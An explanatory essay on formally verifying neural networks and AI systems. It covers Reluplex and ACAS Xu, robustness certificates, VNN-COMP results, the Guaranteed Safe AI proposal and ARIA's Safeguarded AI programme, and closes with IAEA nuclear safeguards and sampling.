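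The interval calculation doesn't use the fact that both units depend on the same inputs. We can use it by splitting into two cases. If *x*<sub>1</sub> ≥ *x*<sub>2</sub>, the second unit gives 0 and *y* = *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>, which is at most 1. If *x*<sub>1</sub> < *x*<sub>2</sub>, the first unit gives 0 and *y* = *x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>, which is also at most 1. So *y* ≤ 1 for every input, which is a tighter bound than we needed.

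In this network, we can avoid the split by using straight lines as bounds. Let *d* = *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>. When *d* is between −1 and 1, ReLU(*d*) is at most (*d* + 1)/2, and ReLU(−*d*) is at most (−*d* + 1)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels *d* and gives *y* ≤ 1. The strongest current tools carry linear bounds like these from layer to layer and split into cases when the bounds are too loose to settle the question.

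Exact proofs take a lot of computation because of splitting. Each unit whose sum could have either sign can be on or off, so each one doubles the number of combinations. Two units have four combinations, and the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network have about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>. Many of these combinations are impossible. In the example, the two units can't both be on, and a single split settled both.

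Reluplex exploits this. It searches for a violation by choosing a value for every unit and then repairing, one at a time, the values that break the network's rules. The repairs extend the simplex method, a standard technique for systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. If every branch ends in a contradiction, the property holds. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10% of the units, the bounds determined the state of all the others. They also gave eight simpler questions to general-purpose solvers, with a limit of four hours each. Two solvers answered none and the best answered three, while Reluplex answered all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

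No known method is fast on every network. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether some input satisfying one set of linear constraints gives an output satisfying another is, in general, NP-complete. A proposed answer is quick to check, but a method that always found answers quickly would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has a fast method.

Their proof turns a standard logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle is a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of three statements to be true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the formula 1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b* − *c*) gives 1 if the condition on *a*, *b* and *c* holds and 0 if it doesn't. The network adds up these results, and the total can equal the number of conditions exactly when the puzzle has a solution. So a method that worked quickly on every network could be used to solve every such puzzle quickly.

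NP-completeness describes the worst case, and verifying the ACAS Xu networks turned out to be much easier than that. But proving a property is harder than refuting it. One bad input refutes a property, and anyone can confirm the refutation by running the network on that input. A proof that no bad input exists may have to cover an enormous number of cases.

### Certificates for small changes to an input

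For most networks, nobody has properties like those of ACAS Xu to prove. It is unclear, for example, what the equivalent of the third property would be for a network that recognises cats. Researchers therefore usually prove local robustness, which needs no description of a cat. A network is locally robust at an input, for a distance δ, if changing each number in the input by up to δ never changes the network's answer.

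Katz and colleagues tested whether small input changes could alter the advice of one ACAS Xu network at five arbitrary input points. At the first point, their solver, Reluplex, found a change of at most 0.05 that altered the advice, and proved that no change of up to 0.025 could. Larger changes tend to take longer to check. At the fifth point, the proof took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

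A robustness certificate guarantees that a network's answer stays the same near one particular input, but not that the answer is right. A network that labels every image "cat" is perfectly robust. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which they can prove robustness. Each certificate is a proof, but certified accuracy is partly an evaluation, because researchers can only estimate from the test set what share of future images will get a certificate.

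Randomized smoothing gives a similar guarantee for networks far too large for exact proofs. The user adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on every noisy copy, and takes the most common answer. A small change to the input only slightly shifts the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a large majority. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the most common answer has a probability of at least *p* (more than a half), the vote gives the same answer for every change of length less than σ × Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*). Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and length is straight-line distance.

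Suppose σ = 0.25, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1, and all of 1,000 noisy copies get the label "cat". The true probability of "cat" could still be below 99.3%, but then the chance of getting 1,000 "cat" labels in a row would be less than one in a thousand. With *p* = 0.993, the formula gives a radius of about 0.61. In a small colour picture with 3,072 values, that radius covers a change of 0.61 to a single value, or of nearly 3 steps out of 255 to every value.

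Like the man's test with the two balls, this guarantee has a known chance of error, which shrinks as more copies are used. It also covers the vote, not the network alone, so the protection requires running the network about a thousand times for each answer. But the method doesn't depend on the network's internals, so the number of units doesn't matter, and a network's size doesn't always rule out a guarantee.

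### Scale in 2025 and 2026

Researchers compare their tools every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 30 sets.

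ACAS Xu is now one of the easy sets. The organisers test properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, and allow 116 seconds for each of the 186 problems. Three tools settled all of them, including property 7, on which Reluplex had run out of time. They proved that the property holds in 139 problems and found violations in the other 47. The fastest tools took about two seconds on many problems, whereas Reluplex averaged more than two and a half hours for each network on which it proved property 1. Some of the improvement comes from graphics processors.

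The largest network in the competition was VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about ten thousand times as many as an ACAS Xu network. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties set for this network, all about changes to the pixels of particular images. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 already had 175 billion parameters in 2020, more than a thousand times as many as VGGNet-16.

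The number of parameters isn't a very good guide to difficulty, though. The competition also included two vision transformers, built from the same kind of parts as today's language models. They have only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and their designers had simplified them to make proofs easier. α,β-CROWN solved only 123 of the 200 problems, each about changes of 1/255 to a small picture. The designers had already removed the problems that a simple method could solve, but transformers are also harder to analyse because they contain operations that, unlike ReLU, are not made of straight pieces.

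People can also train networks to be easier to prove things about, but this lowers their accuracy. Ladner and colleagues list six image classifiers trained in this way. On a standard set of small pictures with ten classes, the best classifier for changes of up to 2/255 was right 83.5% of the time and had a certified accuracy of 66.0%. The best for changes of up to 8/255 was right 57.2% of the time and had a certified accuracy of 35.5%.

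The tools make mistakes. Reluplex used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that its soundness was therefore not guaranteed. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or unsupported. Agate, an unfinished tool, gave 955 such answers, partly because of a last-minute bug in how it reported violations. The fourth-placed tool gave 94, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Rounding had also caused problems with the scoring in previous years, when the organisers accepted violations slightly outside the permitted range. One tool could in principle prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both would get points.

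Errors are hard to detect when nobody knows the right answer. ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs of all 200 vision transformer properties, 77 more than the winner, and got full marks. Its results may have been right, but the rules penalise a false proof only if some tool finds a violation. The designers of this set had removed nearly all the problems in which they could find violations, and they warned that the set might not reveal unsound tools. Ladner and colleagues eventually want every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check, much as Cohn wanted for VIPER.

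### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Most of these tools analyze a network's arithmetic without using an explanation of how the network does its job. Compact proofs, a method described in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), use such an explanation to shorten the proof. Researchers turn the explanation into a checking program, which computes a guaranteed lower bound on the model's accuracy. If the explanation is good, the computation is short and the bound is close to the true accuracy. The bound is still valid if the explanation leaves out something important, but it is well below the true accuracy.

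*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tried this on small transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, for example, there are about 16.8 million possible inputs, and running the model on all of them would be a proof by brute force. If the explanation is that the model gives most weight to the largest number and copies it, the checker can instead examine how the model compares pairs of numbers and how well it copies each number, which takes far fewer steps.

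Greater understanding gave shorter proofs in these experiments, but the models had a single layer and lacked some standard parts of a language model. The main obstacle was what the paper calls "structureless errors". A real model never fits its explanation exactly, and a proof has to assume that all the small deviations push the answer in the worst direction. These deviations compound, so the guaranteed accuracy may be much lower than the real accuracy. Larger models would have more layers in which the deviations could compound.

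Picking the largest number is also a task with a definite right answer, which the checker can compute for itself.

### Why nobody can write "harmless" as a formula

Even a tool that could prove properties of networks of any size would need to be given a property to prove. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) point out in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* that formal verification takes three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property. The difficulties with network size concern the system model, but the environment model and the property may be harder to provide.

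The environment of a traditional program is usually simple to describe. A device driver, for example, receives certain signals through a well-defined interface, and engineers can allow for every possible sequence of them. Seshia and colleagues contrast this with a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, where it may be impossible even to list everything about the street that matters, let alone everything that could happen. If engineers instead let pedestrians in the model do anything, the verifier will report huge numbers of crashes that would never happen.

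The property is hard to specify for a different reason. Seshia and colleagues ask what the specification would be for the part of the car's software that tells people apart from other objects. A complete one would be a formula that determines from the pixels of any image whether it shows a person. Engineers who had such a formula would hardly need the network. Seshia and colleagues write that a formal specification may even be impossible for some tasks.

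They propose specifying the whole system instead. "The car keeps a minimum distance from every object" is easy to write down and doesn't mention image recognition. They also suggest working out what the car has to assume about its surroundings and checking those assumptions while it drives. If one fails, a simpler, verified module could take over.

This works for cars because the harm to avoid is largely a matter of distances. "Harmless" is much more difficult to specify for a language model. Its input and output are both text, and the same text can be harmless or dangerous depending on who reads it. A table of lethal drug doses is useful to a nurse and dangerous to someone in despair, and no formula over the text alone can distinguish them. Nor can a formula for "honest" compare only the question with the answer. It would have to cover whether the answer is true, and also whether the model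 was trying to mislead, which depends on what happens inside it. We could specify the whole system, as Seshia and colleagues recommend, but then it would include the readers and what they do next. (The proposal called Guaranteed Safe AI takes on this larger task.)

ACAS Xu's five inputs are physical quantities with known units, and the lookup table gave a standard for the right advice. Both helped with verification, but no comparable table defines good conduct for an AI model.

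The closest thing in the competition is safeNLP, a set of problems that Marco Casadio and colleagues contributed. Half of it concerns chatbots that should disclose that they are machines, and the other half concerns harmful medical advice. For the first half, they took sentences in which a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. They made variants of each sentence with typing errors, changed words or new phrasing, and used a language model to convert each variant into a list of 30 numbers. The property to prove is that a small network gives the right label to every point in the smallest box that contains all the variants of a sentence. Ladner and colleagues report that the two best tools settled all 1,080 problems, proving the property in 418 and finding violations in 662.

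The violations may not matter, because a point in the box need not correspond to any sentence. The proofs are also limited, because a user can always phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box. Even a perfect score would mean only that the small network recognises the question, not that the chatbot answers it honestly. The designers sensibly suggest using such networks as filters for larger models. But the verification replaces the claim "the chatbot discloses that it is a machine" with a statement about boxes in a 30-dimensional space, which leaves out much of the claim's meaning.

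### If AI writes the proofs

The best reason to expect both obstacles to shrink is that AI can now do much of the work of overcoming them. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to create a tool called Vibecheck in two months. It came second in the 2026 competition, settling 3,108 problems in the main track to the winner's 3,164, with no wrong answers. The same group's older tool, nnenum, came eleventh. If AI can build a verifier this good in two months, it could presumably also search for explanations of larger networks and turn them into compact proofs.

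Proof-writing AI can also avoid the size problem if people deploy a program it writes instead of the network itself. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark argued that a powerful network could write an ordinary program together with a proof that the program meets its specification. A small checker then examines the proof, so nobody needs to trust or understand the network. Tegmark reported success rates of 27% in the proof language Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny, and expected them to rise soon. AI systems have become far better at formal proof since then.

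This should work well for software that people already know how to specify. It doesn't work for jobs that only a neural network can do, such as holding a conversation, because the theorem would still have to be about the network. Better provers may not be enough for those proofs, since computer scientists don't expect every true property of every network to have a short proof. But developers need a proof only for the network they choose to deploy, and they could train it to make the proof easier if they accept a loss of performance like the one in the image classifiers.

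Specifications will probably be slower to improve. Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, names two overwhelming obstacles to having AI write programs: the difficulty of specifying goals, and hallucination, the tendency of AI models to make things up. A proof checker rejects made-up arguments, but it doesn't fix a badly specified goal.

AI could also help specify goals by drafting a formula and then looking for cases where it conflicts with people's judgement. Roughly this happened with property 2 of ACAS Xu, and an AI could repeat the process thousands of times. I expect useful results for narrow rules whose violations people can easily recognise, such as "this agent never sends a file outside the company". "Harmless" would be harder. The ACAS Xu team misjudged a property that fits on one line, and a formula for "harmless" might run to thousands of pages, which somebody would have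 to compare with what people mean by the word.

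## Guaranteed Safe AI: a proposal to prove that an AI's effects are safe

Proving that a language model is harmless would require a mathematical description of its readers and their surroundings, as well as a formula for harm. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed building such descriptions and proving that an AI's effects are safe if the descriptions are accurate. The 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent researchers who warn of disaster from advanced AI. They also include Sanjit Seshia, who had argued for specifying whole systems, and Clark Barrett, who had helped create Reluplex.

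They wanted something stronger than testing. As they point out, testers examined ChatGPT for several months, and users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, expressed the difference in formulas. An evaluation covers only a finite list of questions, whereas Dalrymple wanted a bound that holds for every starting condition *C* in an infinite family *I*:

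for all *C* in *I*, P(unsafe outcome, starting from *C*) ≤ *p*.

This still allows some chance of failure, but the bound no longer depends on which conditions a tester happened to try.

The framework has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, the safety specification says which effects are acceptable, and the verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification. By definition, a Guaranteed Safe AI system has a quantitative guarantee that satisfies certain conditions. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where feasible, it should do this by conservative over-approximation, which means allowing for more than can really happen. The specification has to encode the level of risk that society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. The verifier's evidence can be a "proof certificate,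 probabilistic bound, asymptotic guarantee, or other comparable assurance", and it concerns only the system's behaviour in the world model.

In an example specification from Dalrymple's plan, the probability that the AI harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing must be below 1 in 10,000. This is a specification about the world, in McCarthy's sense, and it assumes that somebody has already defined "harmed".

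The verifier can examine the AI system in advance or check each output before it takes effect. Checking outputs doesn't require proving anything about the network, so the network's size matters much less. For example, a network could propose a schedule for a power grid along with a proof that the schedule is safe. Tegmark has a similar proposal, in which networks write programs that come with proofs. Dalrymple calls a safeguard that checks AI-written proofs a "gatekeeper", though his plan also involved training networks whose properties are easier to prove.

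### Grades of world model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options for each part by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The three scales are separate, so level 4 in one column does not correspond to level 4 in another.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
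| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned causal models, checked against models by scientists | Ordinary language, interpreted by an AI | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written formulas for limited properties | Tests generated at random from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics | Logic, with neural networks to recognise human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
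| 5 | None, because the specification covers every possible world | AI-written parts that people have audited | The same search, also using the system's internal states |
| 6 | – | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every context | The same sampling, also using internal states |
| 8 | – | – | Sampling with a formula for how much remains uncovered |
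| 9 | – | – | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The best world model is none at all, because a proof that a property holds however the world behaves makes no assumption about the world that could turn out to be false. The ACAS Xu theorems are roughly like this. They hold however the intruder aircraft flies, which is also why they can't guarantee that the two aircraft miss each other.

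A project can mix levels, for example by using strong models of its sensors and weaker ones of its human users. Since people are too complex to model accurately, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities. The verifier then has to show that the specification holds for every listed behaviour.

The word "verifier" covers very different kinds of evidence. Levels 1 to 5 are evaluation, while level 9 includes formal verification. Levels 6 and 7 give asymptotic guarantees, meaning that the verifier would eventually reach the right answer. These are hard to use in practice because the results so far mean little unless you know how much work is enough. Level 8 adds that information. The paper's definition accepts asymptotic guarantees, but its discussion of verifiers requires level 8 or above for strong guarantees. A buyer who hears that a system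 has a Guaranteed Safe AI verifier should therefore ask which level it reached.

Level 10 would suit De Millo and colleagues, who wanted people to read proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues think level 9 is enough for formal proofs, because a program of a few hundred lines can check them.

### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories order custom DNA from companies that synthesize it, and someone could order the genome of a dangerous virus. Screening such orders is one of the paper's eight example applications. The specification is to reject sequences that could help produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other harmful substances, and to accept useful ones. The world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease. The AI system is a "bioengineering agent" that verifies, for each sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below a conservative bound. None of the eight examples lists the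 verifier separately, and in this one the AI seems to do the verifying itself.

Suppose a customer orders a sequence of 3,000 letters and the agent returns a proof that the risk is below one in a million. The specification already contains assumptions, because someone had to choose the one-in-a-million threshold and define "could be used", which depends on the user's skill and equipment. A vaccine maker may also need a gene from a pathogen, and that order would fall under both halves of the specification.

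The world model adds more assumptions. It has to predict what the sequence does in a cell and how that affects a person. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that have to be observed. The model also has to cover the customer, who could order a virus in harmless-looking pieces from several companies and join them together. A proof about one order therefore assumes something about all the other orders.

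The verifier adds only the assumption that the proof checker works. The company must still assume that the synthesizer makes the sequence the agent approved, and that nobody can send orders to the machine by another route.

The paper also mentions a narrower goal, "DNA synthesizers that provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens". The specification is then a list of forbidden sequences, and the world model only has to cover the machine. Biologists write the list and decide how close a match to forbid beforehand, so the proof itself needs no biology. The proof gives no protection against a virus that they left out.

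### Why observations can't verify a world model

The main objection to the framework is that a proof holds only relative to the world model. If the model leaves out something important, the system can be dangerous even though the proof is correct. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) made a similar argument about computer models of groundwater, climate and nuclear waste sites in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*. Policymakers were relying on such models, and modellers had started to call them "verified".

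Oreskes and colleagues argued that people can verify a statement only in a closed system, where the premises include everything relevant. In their example, somebody says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but the speaker is out because of a death in the family. The statement was sincere but incomplete. A visitor who instead finds the speaker at home can't conclude it is raining, since the speaker may have decided to stay in and work in fine weather. People make the same mistake when they conclude that a model is true because its predictions came true.

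Mathematical proofs are closed in this sense, but a groundwater model is open, because it needs data about rock that nobody has fully measured. Different models can fit the same measurements, and two errors can cancel so that a faulty model looks right. Some hydrologists tuned their models on one part of the data, compared the results with the rest, and called the second step "verification". The results usually didn't match the remaining data, and the hydrologists then tuned the models further.

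Observations can still confirm a model to some degree. The more numerous and varied its successful predictions, the more likely the model is to be sound. But Oreskes and colleagues wrote that showing that a model accurately represents the real processes is "not even a theoretical possibility", the same words Fetzer had used about guaranteeing a program's performance. They expected this to apply to many AI models too.

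Other modellers use the terms differently. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, found that some ecologists called validation essential and others impossible. Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, argue that verification, by which they mean checking the code and the numerical solution, can give a high degree of confidence, and that validation is the bottleneck. Much of this disagreement is about what the terms mean, since Oreskes and colleagues accept that the mathematical components of a model may be verifiable.

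In Guaranteed Safe AI, a proof that the risk is one in a million isn't very reassuring if there is a one in a hundred chance that the world model leaves out something deadly.

Conservative over-approximation is a partial answer, because a model can be inaccurate in its details as long as it allows for whatever actually happens. For example, a model that lets pedestrians move in any direction at up to 10 metres a second covers nearly everyone without predicting what anyone will do. But it makes the car too cautious. Under this model, somebody standing two metres from the lane could be in front of the car a fifth of a second later, so the car could hardly pass anyone on a pavement. Lowering the limit to 2 metres a second gives the car a full second, but a running child would break the assumption.

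### Dickson's critique and the replies

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs would not provide strong guarantees against the most worrying AI threats in the near term. One of his examples is the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a tool called PropCheck to show that the software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave the other 80%.

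Biology looked much harder. Dickson claimed that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people requires simulating the virus and an entire human body over several years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes, but a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Collecting the starting data would also be hard. Scientists at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

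Dickson was partly criticising a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues had made. Dickson writes that advocates mostly want guaranteed failure rates of 0%, but the paper's definition allows probabilistic bounds. A commenter on the essay also objected that checking whether a synthesizer will make something harmful is a narrower question and doesn't require simulating a body. That is a good reply if the synthesizer only has to refuse a list of forbidden pathogens. But the paper's example covers anything that could harm human health, where Dickson's objection is much stronger. A company could over-approximate by refusing every sequence not already known to be harmless, but it would then turn away a lot of new research.

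Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model, and replied that a guarantee can account for the model's uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. With ε at 1 in 10,000, that is about 90% for 1,000 steps and 37% for 10,000. The calculation is correct, but ε has to come from observations. ε is also hard to estimate when there is an adversary, because somebody who wants a dangerous sequence will look for cases the model gets wrong.

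They also argue that an AI capable of complicated, dangerous plans must predict the world well, so good world models must be possible. But an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while the verifier has to cover every such plan. The AI's knowledge might also be in a form nobody can audit. Their better argument is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model makes these explicit, so regulators can challenge them. This is a good reason to write the model down, though it doesn't make the model more likely to be correct.

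Dalrymple and colleagues also adopt the safeguard that Seshia and colleagues had suggested for self-driving cars. The system checks the model's assumptions during the drive and, if one of them fails, switches to a simpler backup controller, because a moving car can't be left without a driver. This works when the error is detected before it causes harm and there is something safe to fall back on. A car can often slow down in time, but a company can't recall a virus once an outbreak has revealed the error in the company's model.

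Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that proof certificates would require minimal trust between the parties, and compared the certificates to the checks that made nuclear treaties possible. Dickson's last objection was that people would still need a way to know that the machine described in a proof is the machine in front of them. The user of a chatbot on the internet can't see the machine. Dickson concluded that guarantees about deployed systems would need intensive, continuous physical inspections.

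Some people who like formal verification have similar doubts. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) agreed with Dalrymple and colleagues on using a portfolio of methods, but said that many papers "substantially over-claim".

### What incompleteness results rule out

Mathematics doesn't rule out proving that a particular AI is safe, though some critics argue that it does. They point to two theorems. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. In 1953 Henry Rice extended this to every non-trivial question about what programs compute. These theorems only rule out a single method that works on all programs. The seL4 team needed a proof for just one kernel, and it designed the kernel with the proof in mind. Engineers can likewise reject any AI design they can't prove safe.

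*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) presents a newer result. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits. Hasan encodes an AI's input, its output and the policy it should follow as a single string *x*. Hasan's theorem is that for any sound formal theory, once *n* is large enough, the theory can't prove any statement of the form "*x* complies with the policy, and its complexity is more than *n*".

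To see why, suppose the theory could prove such a statement for *n* = one billion. A program could then check all possible proofs in order until it found a proof of such a statement, and print the string the statement is about. The program would contain little more than the rules of the theory and the number one billion, which should take far fewer than a billion bits. So a short program would print a string that no short program can print, which is a contradiction.

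The problem comes entirely from the part about complexity. Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974 that a formal theory can't prove that a string's complexity exceeds a certain threshold, a result that has nothing to do with policies. Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case above a given complexity doesn't follow from this. Suppose the policy is that a car's stopping distance must be shorter than the gap ahead. A program can check this by arithmetic, even if the record of the case also contains a billion random bits from a camera. The theory can then prove that the case complies, even though it can't prove that the record is complex.

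For some more complicated policies, a given theory can't certify every compliant case, but proofs about particular systems are still possible. Hasan says the limit applies to universal certification, and recommends attaching a proof to each individual case, which is close to what Dalrymple and colleagues propose.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple was able to try out the framework as director of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The 2024 plan was to demonstrate a gatekeeper in at least one area, such as balancing an electricity grid, where deploying it fully would be worth billions of pounds. Dalrymple hoped success would help persuade the main AI developers and governments to use frontier AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees.

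The programme had three technical areas: tools for writing models, specifications and proofs; machine learning; and applications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects, which were meant to produce a single dissertation-length definition of the languages needed. Nine teams received funding to work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

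By November 2025, ARIA had cancelled the machine learning area, which would have given £18 million to one non-profit organisation. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations. He now thought general AI progress would soon provide many of the capabilities the money was meant to develop. ARIA later dropped its next round of applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, took over as director.

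In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann also says that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. The £18 million went to tools instead. The programme is due to end in late 2027 and now concentrates on using AI agents to produce software and other designs with machine-checked proofs. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets include containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices.

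The new projects mostly try to prove that software is secure, which is easier than proving that an AI's effects on the world are safe. For security proofs, the world model only has to describe the computer and what an attacker can do. ARIA requires teams to state their threat models and assumptions, much as Cohn wanted for VIPER, and a separate red team will attack each verified system.

Dickson had also recommended using formal methods on code. But ARIA says it changed direction because of the speed of AI progress, and has not said that world modelling failed. Ammann still plans to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve.

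So far the programme has mainly produced groundwork. One applications team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes and identified promising uses. Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, two theorists funded by the programme, wrote an April 2026 paper on combining Lyapunov functions, which certify that a system is stable. As of December 2026, ARIA has reported no AI controller operating in the real world under the kind of guarantee Dalrymple planned.

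The programme's research now includes Dickson's question about matching a proof to a machine. Ammann writes that people who didn't produce a proof need good reason to trust that it "actually pertains to the system in question", and lists this among the unsolved problems.

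## Nuclear safeguards: checking that states keep a treaty

The checks that made nuclear treaties possible end in a judgement, not a proof, although Dalrymple and colleagues compared proof certificates to them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspected nuclear material since 1962 and has published its methods in detail.

The main treaty the IAEA checks is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states. Every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and accepts IAEA checks, called safeguards, on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The agency's most basic finding is that a state has not diverted its declared material. Diverting material means removing it from peaceful use to make a weapon or for some unknown purpose.

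### Accounts, seals and cotton swipes

Each state declares what nuclear material it has and where it is. The operator of each plant keeps accounts and takes stock at least once a year. The opening stock plus whatever arrived, minus whatever left, should equal the closing stock. Any difference is called "material unaccounted for".

At a reactor, an inspector can count the fuel assemblies, so a missing one is fairly obvious. At a plant that handles powders and liquids, the accounts almost never balance exactly, because every measurement has some error. In a booklet from the early 1980s, the IAEA put the uncertainty at about 1% of the material measured. For a plant that handles 800 kg of plutonium a year, that is 8 kg, roughly enough for a bomb.

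Suppose the measurement error in a plant's accounts has a standard deviation of 8 kg, and the agency investigates only if the accounts are off by more than twice that, or 16 kg. It would then investigate a plant with nothing missing about 5% of the time, but a plant missing 8 kg through theft only 16% of the time. Raising the threshold to 24 kg would nearly eliminate false alarms but cut the chance of detecting the theft to about 2%. Only better instruments would reduce both kinds of error.

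A state could instead falsify the accounts so that they balance even though some containers are empty. Inspectors can catch this only by measuring the containers themselves. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists other tricks, such as replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies or borrowing material from another plant until the inspectors leave.

Seals and cameras save inspectors from measuring everything again on each visit. An intact seal is evidence that nobody has opened a container since the last measurement, and a camera above a storage pond can record somebody lifting out spent fuel.

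Inspectors also wipe surfaces with very clean cotton cloths, which laboratories examine for particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. The mixture of uranium isotopes in a single particle can reveal that a plant has enriched uranium further than it declared. Stray dust could falsely incriminate a state, so inspectors work in pairs and only one of them touches the cloth. They may also swipe their own hands and clothes before going in.

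### How much material, and how soon

The standard safeguards agreement aims for "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". A significant quantity is roughly the amount that might be enough to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. What counts as "timely" depends on how long it would take to turn the material into metal bomb parts. The goals in the last column are from the IAEA's 2001 glossary.

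| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), not yet used in a reactor | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
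| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235, as in about 10 tonnes of natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

A state with plutonium metal could therefore finish the bomb parts well within the one-month goal, if it had prepared everything else. The IAEA knew this, but explained in its booklet that a full stocktaking means stopping the plant and cleaning out the equipment. This often takes longer than ten days, so a plant that did it every ten days would never produce anything. The IAEA wrote that its detection goals "cannot be deduced from physical or technical axioms" and are partly a matter of policy.

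Roberts argues in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* that the IAEA can't afford to meet even these goals everywhere, and that many of the facilities concerned are very low risk. The agency now sets targets for each state separately, based partly on how that state could acquire material for a bomb.

### Why 37 items out of 100

Inspectors usually measure a random sample. Suppose a store holds 100 cans, each supposed to contain 1.6 kg of plutonium. A state that wants 8 kg has to empty five of them. How many cans should an inspector measure to have a 90% chance of finding at least one empty can?

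If the inspector picks *n* of the *N* cans, any particular can escapes with probability 1 − *n*/*N*. All *D* empty cans therefore escape with a probability of about (1 − *n*/*N*)<sup>*D*</sup>. Setting this equal to β, the chance of a miss that the inspector will accept, and solving for *n* gives the agency's formula:

*n* = *N* × (1 − β<sup>1/*D*</sup>).

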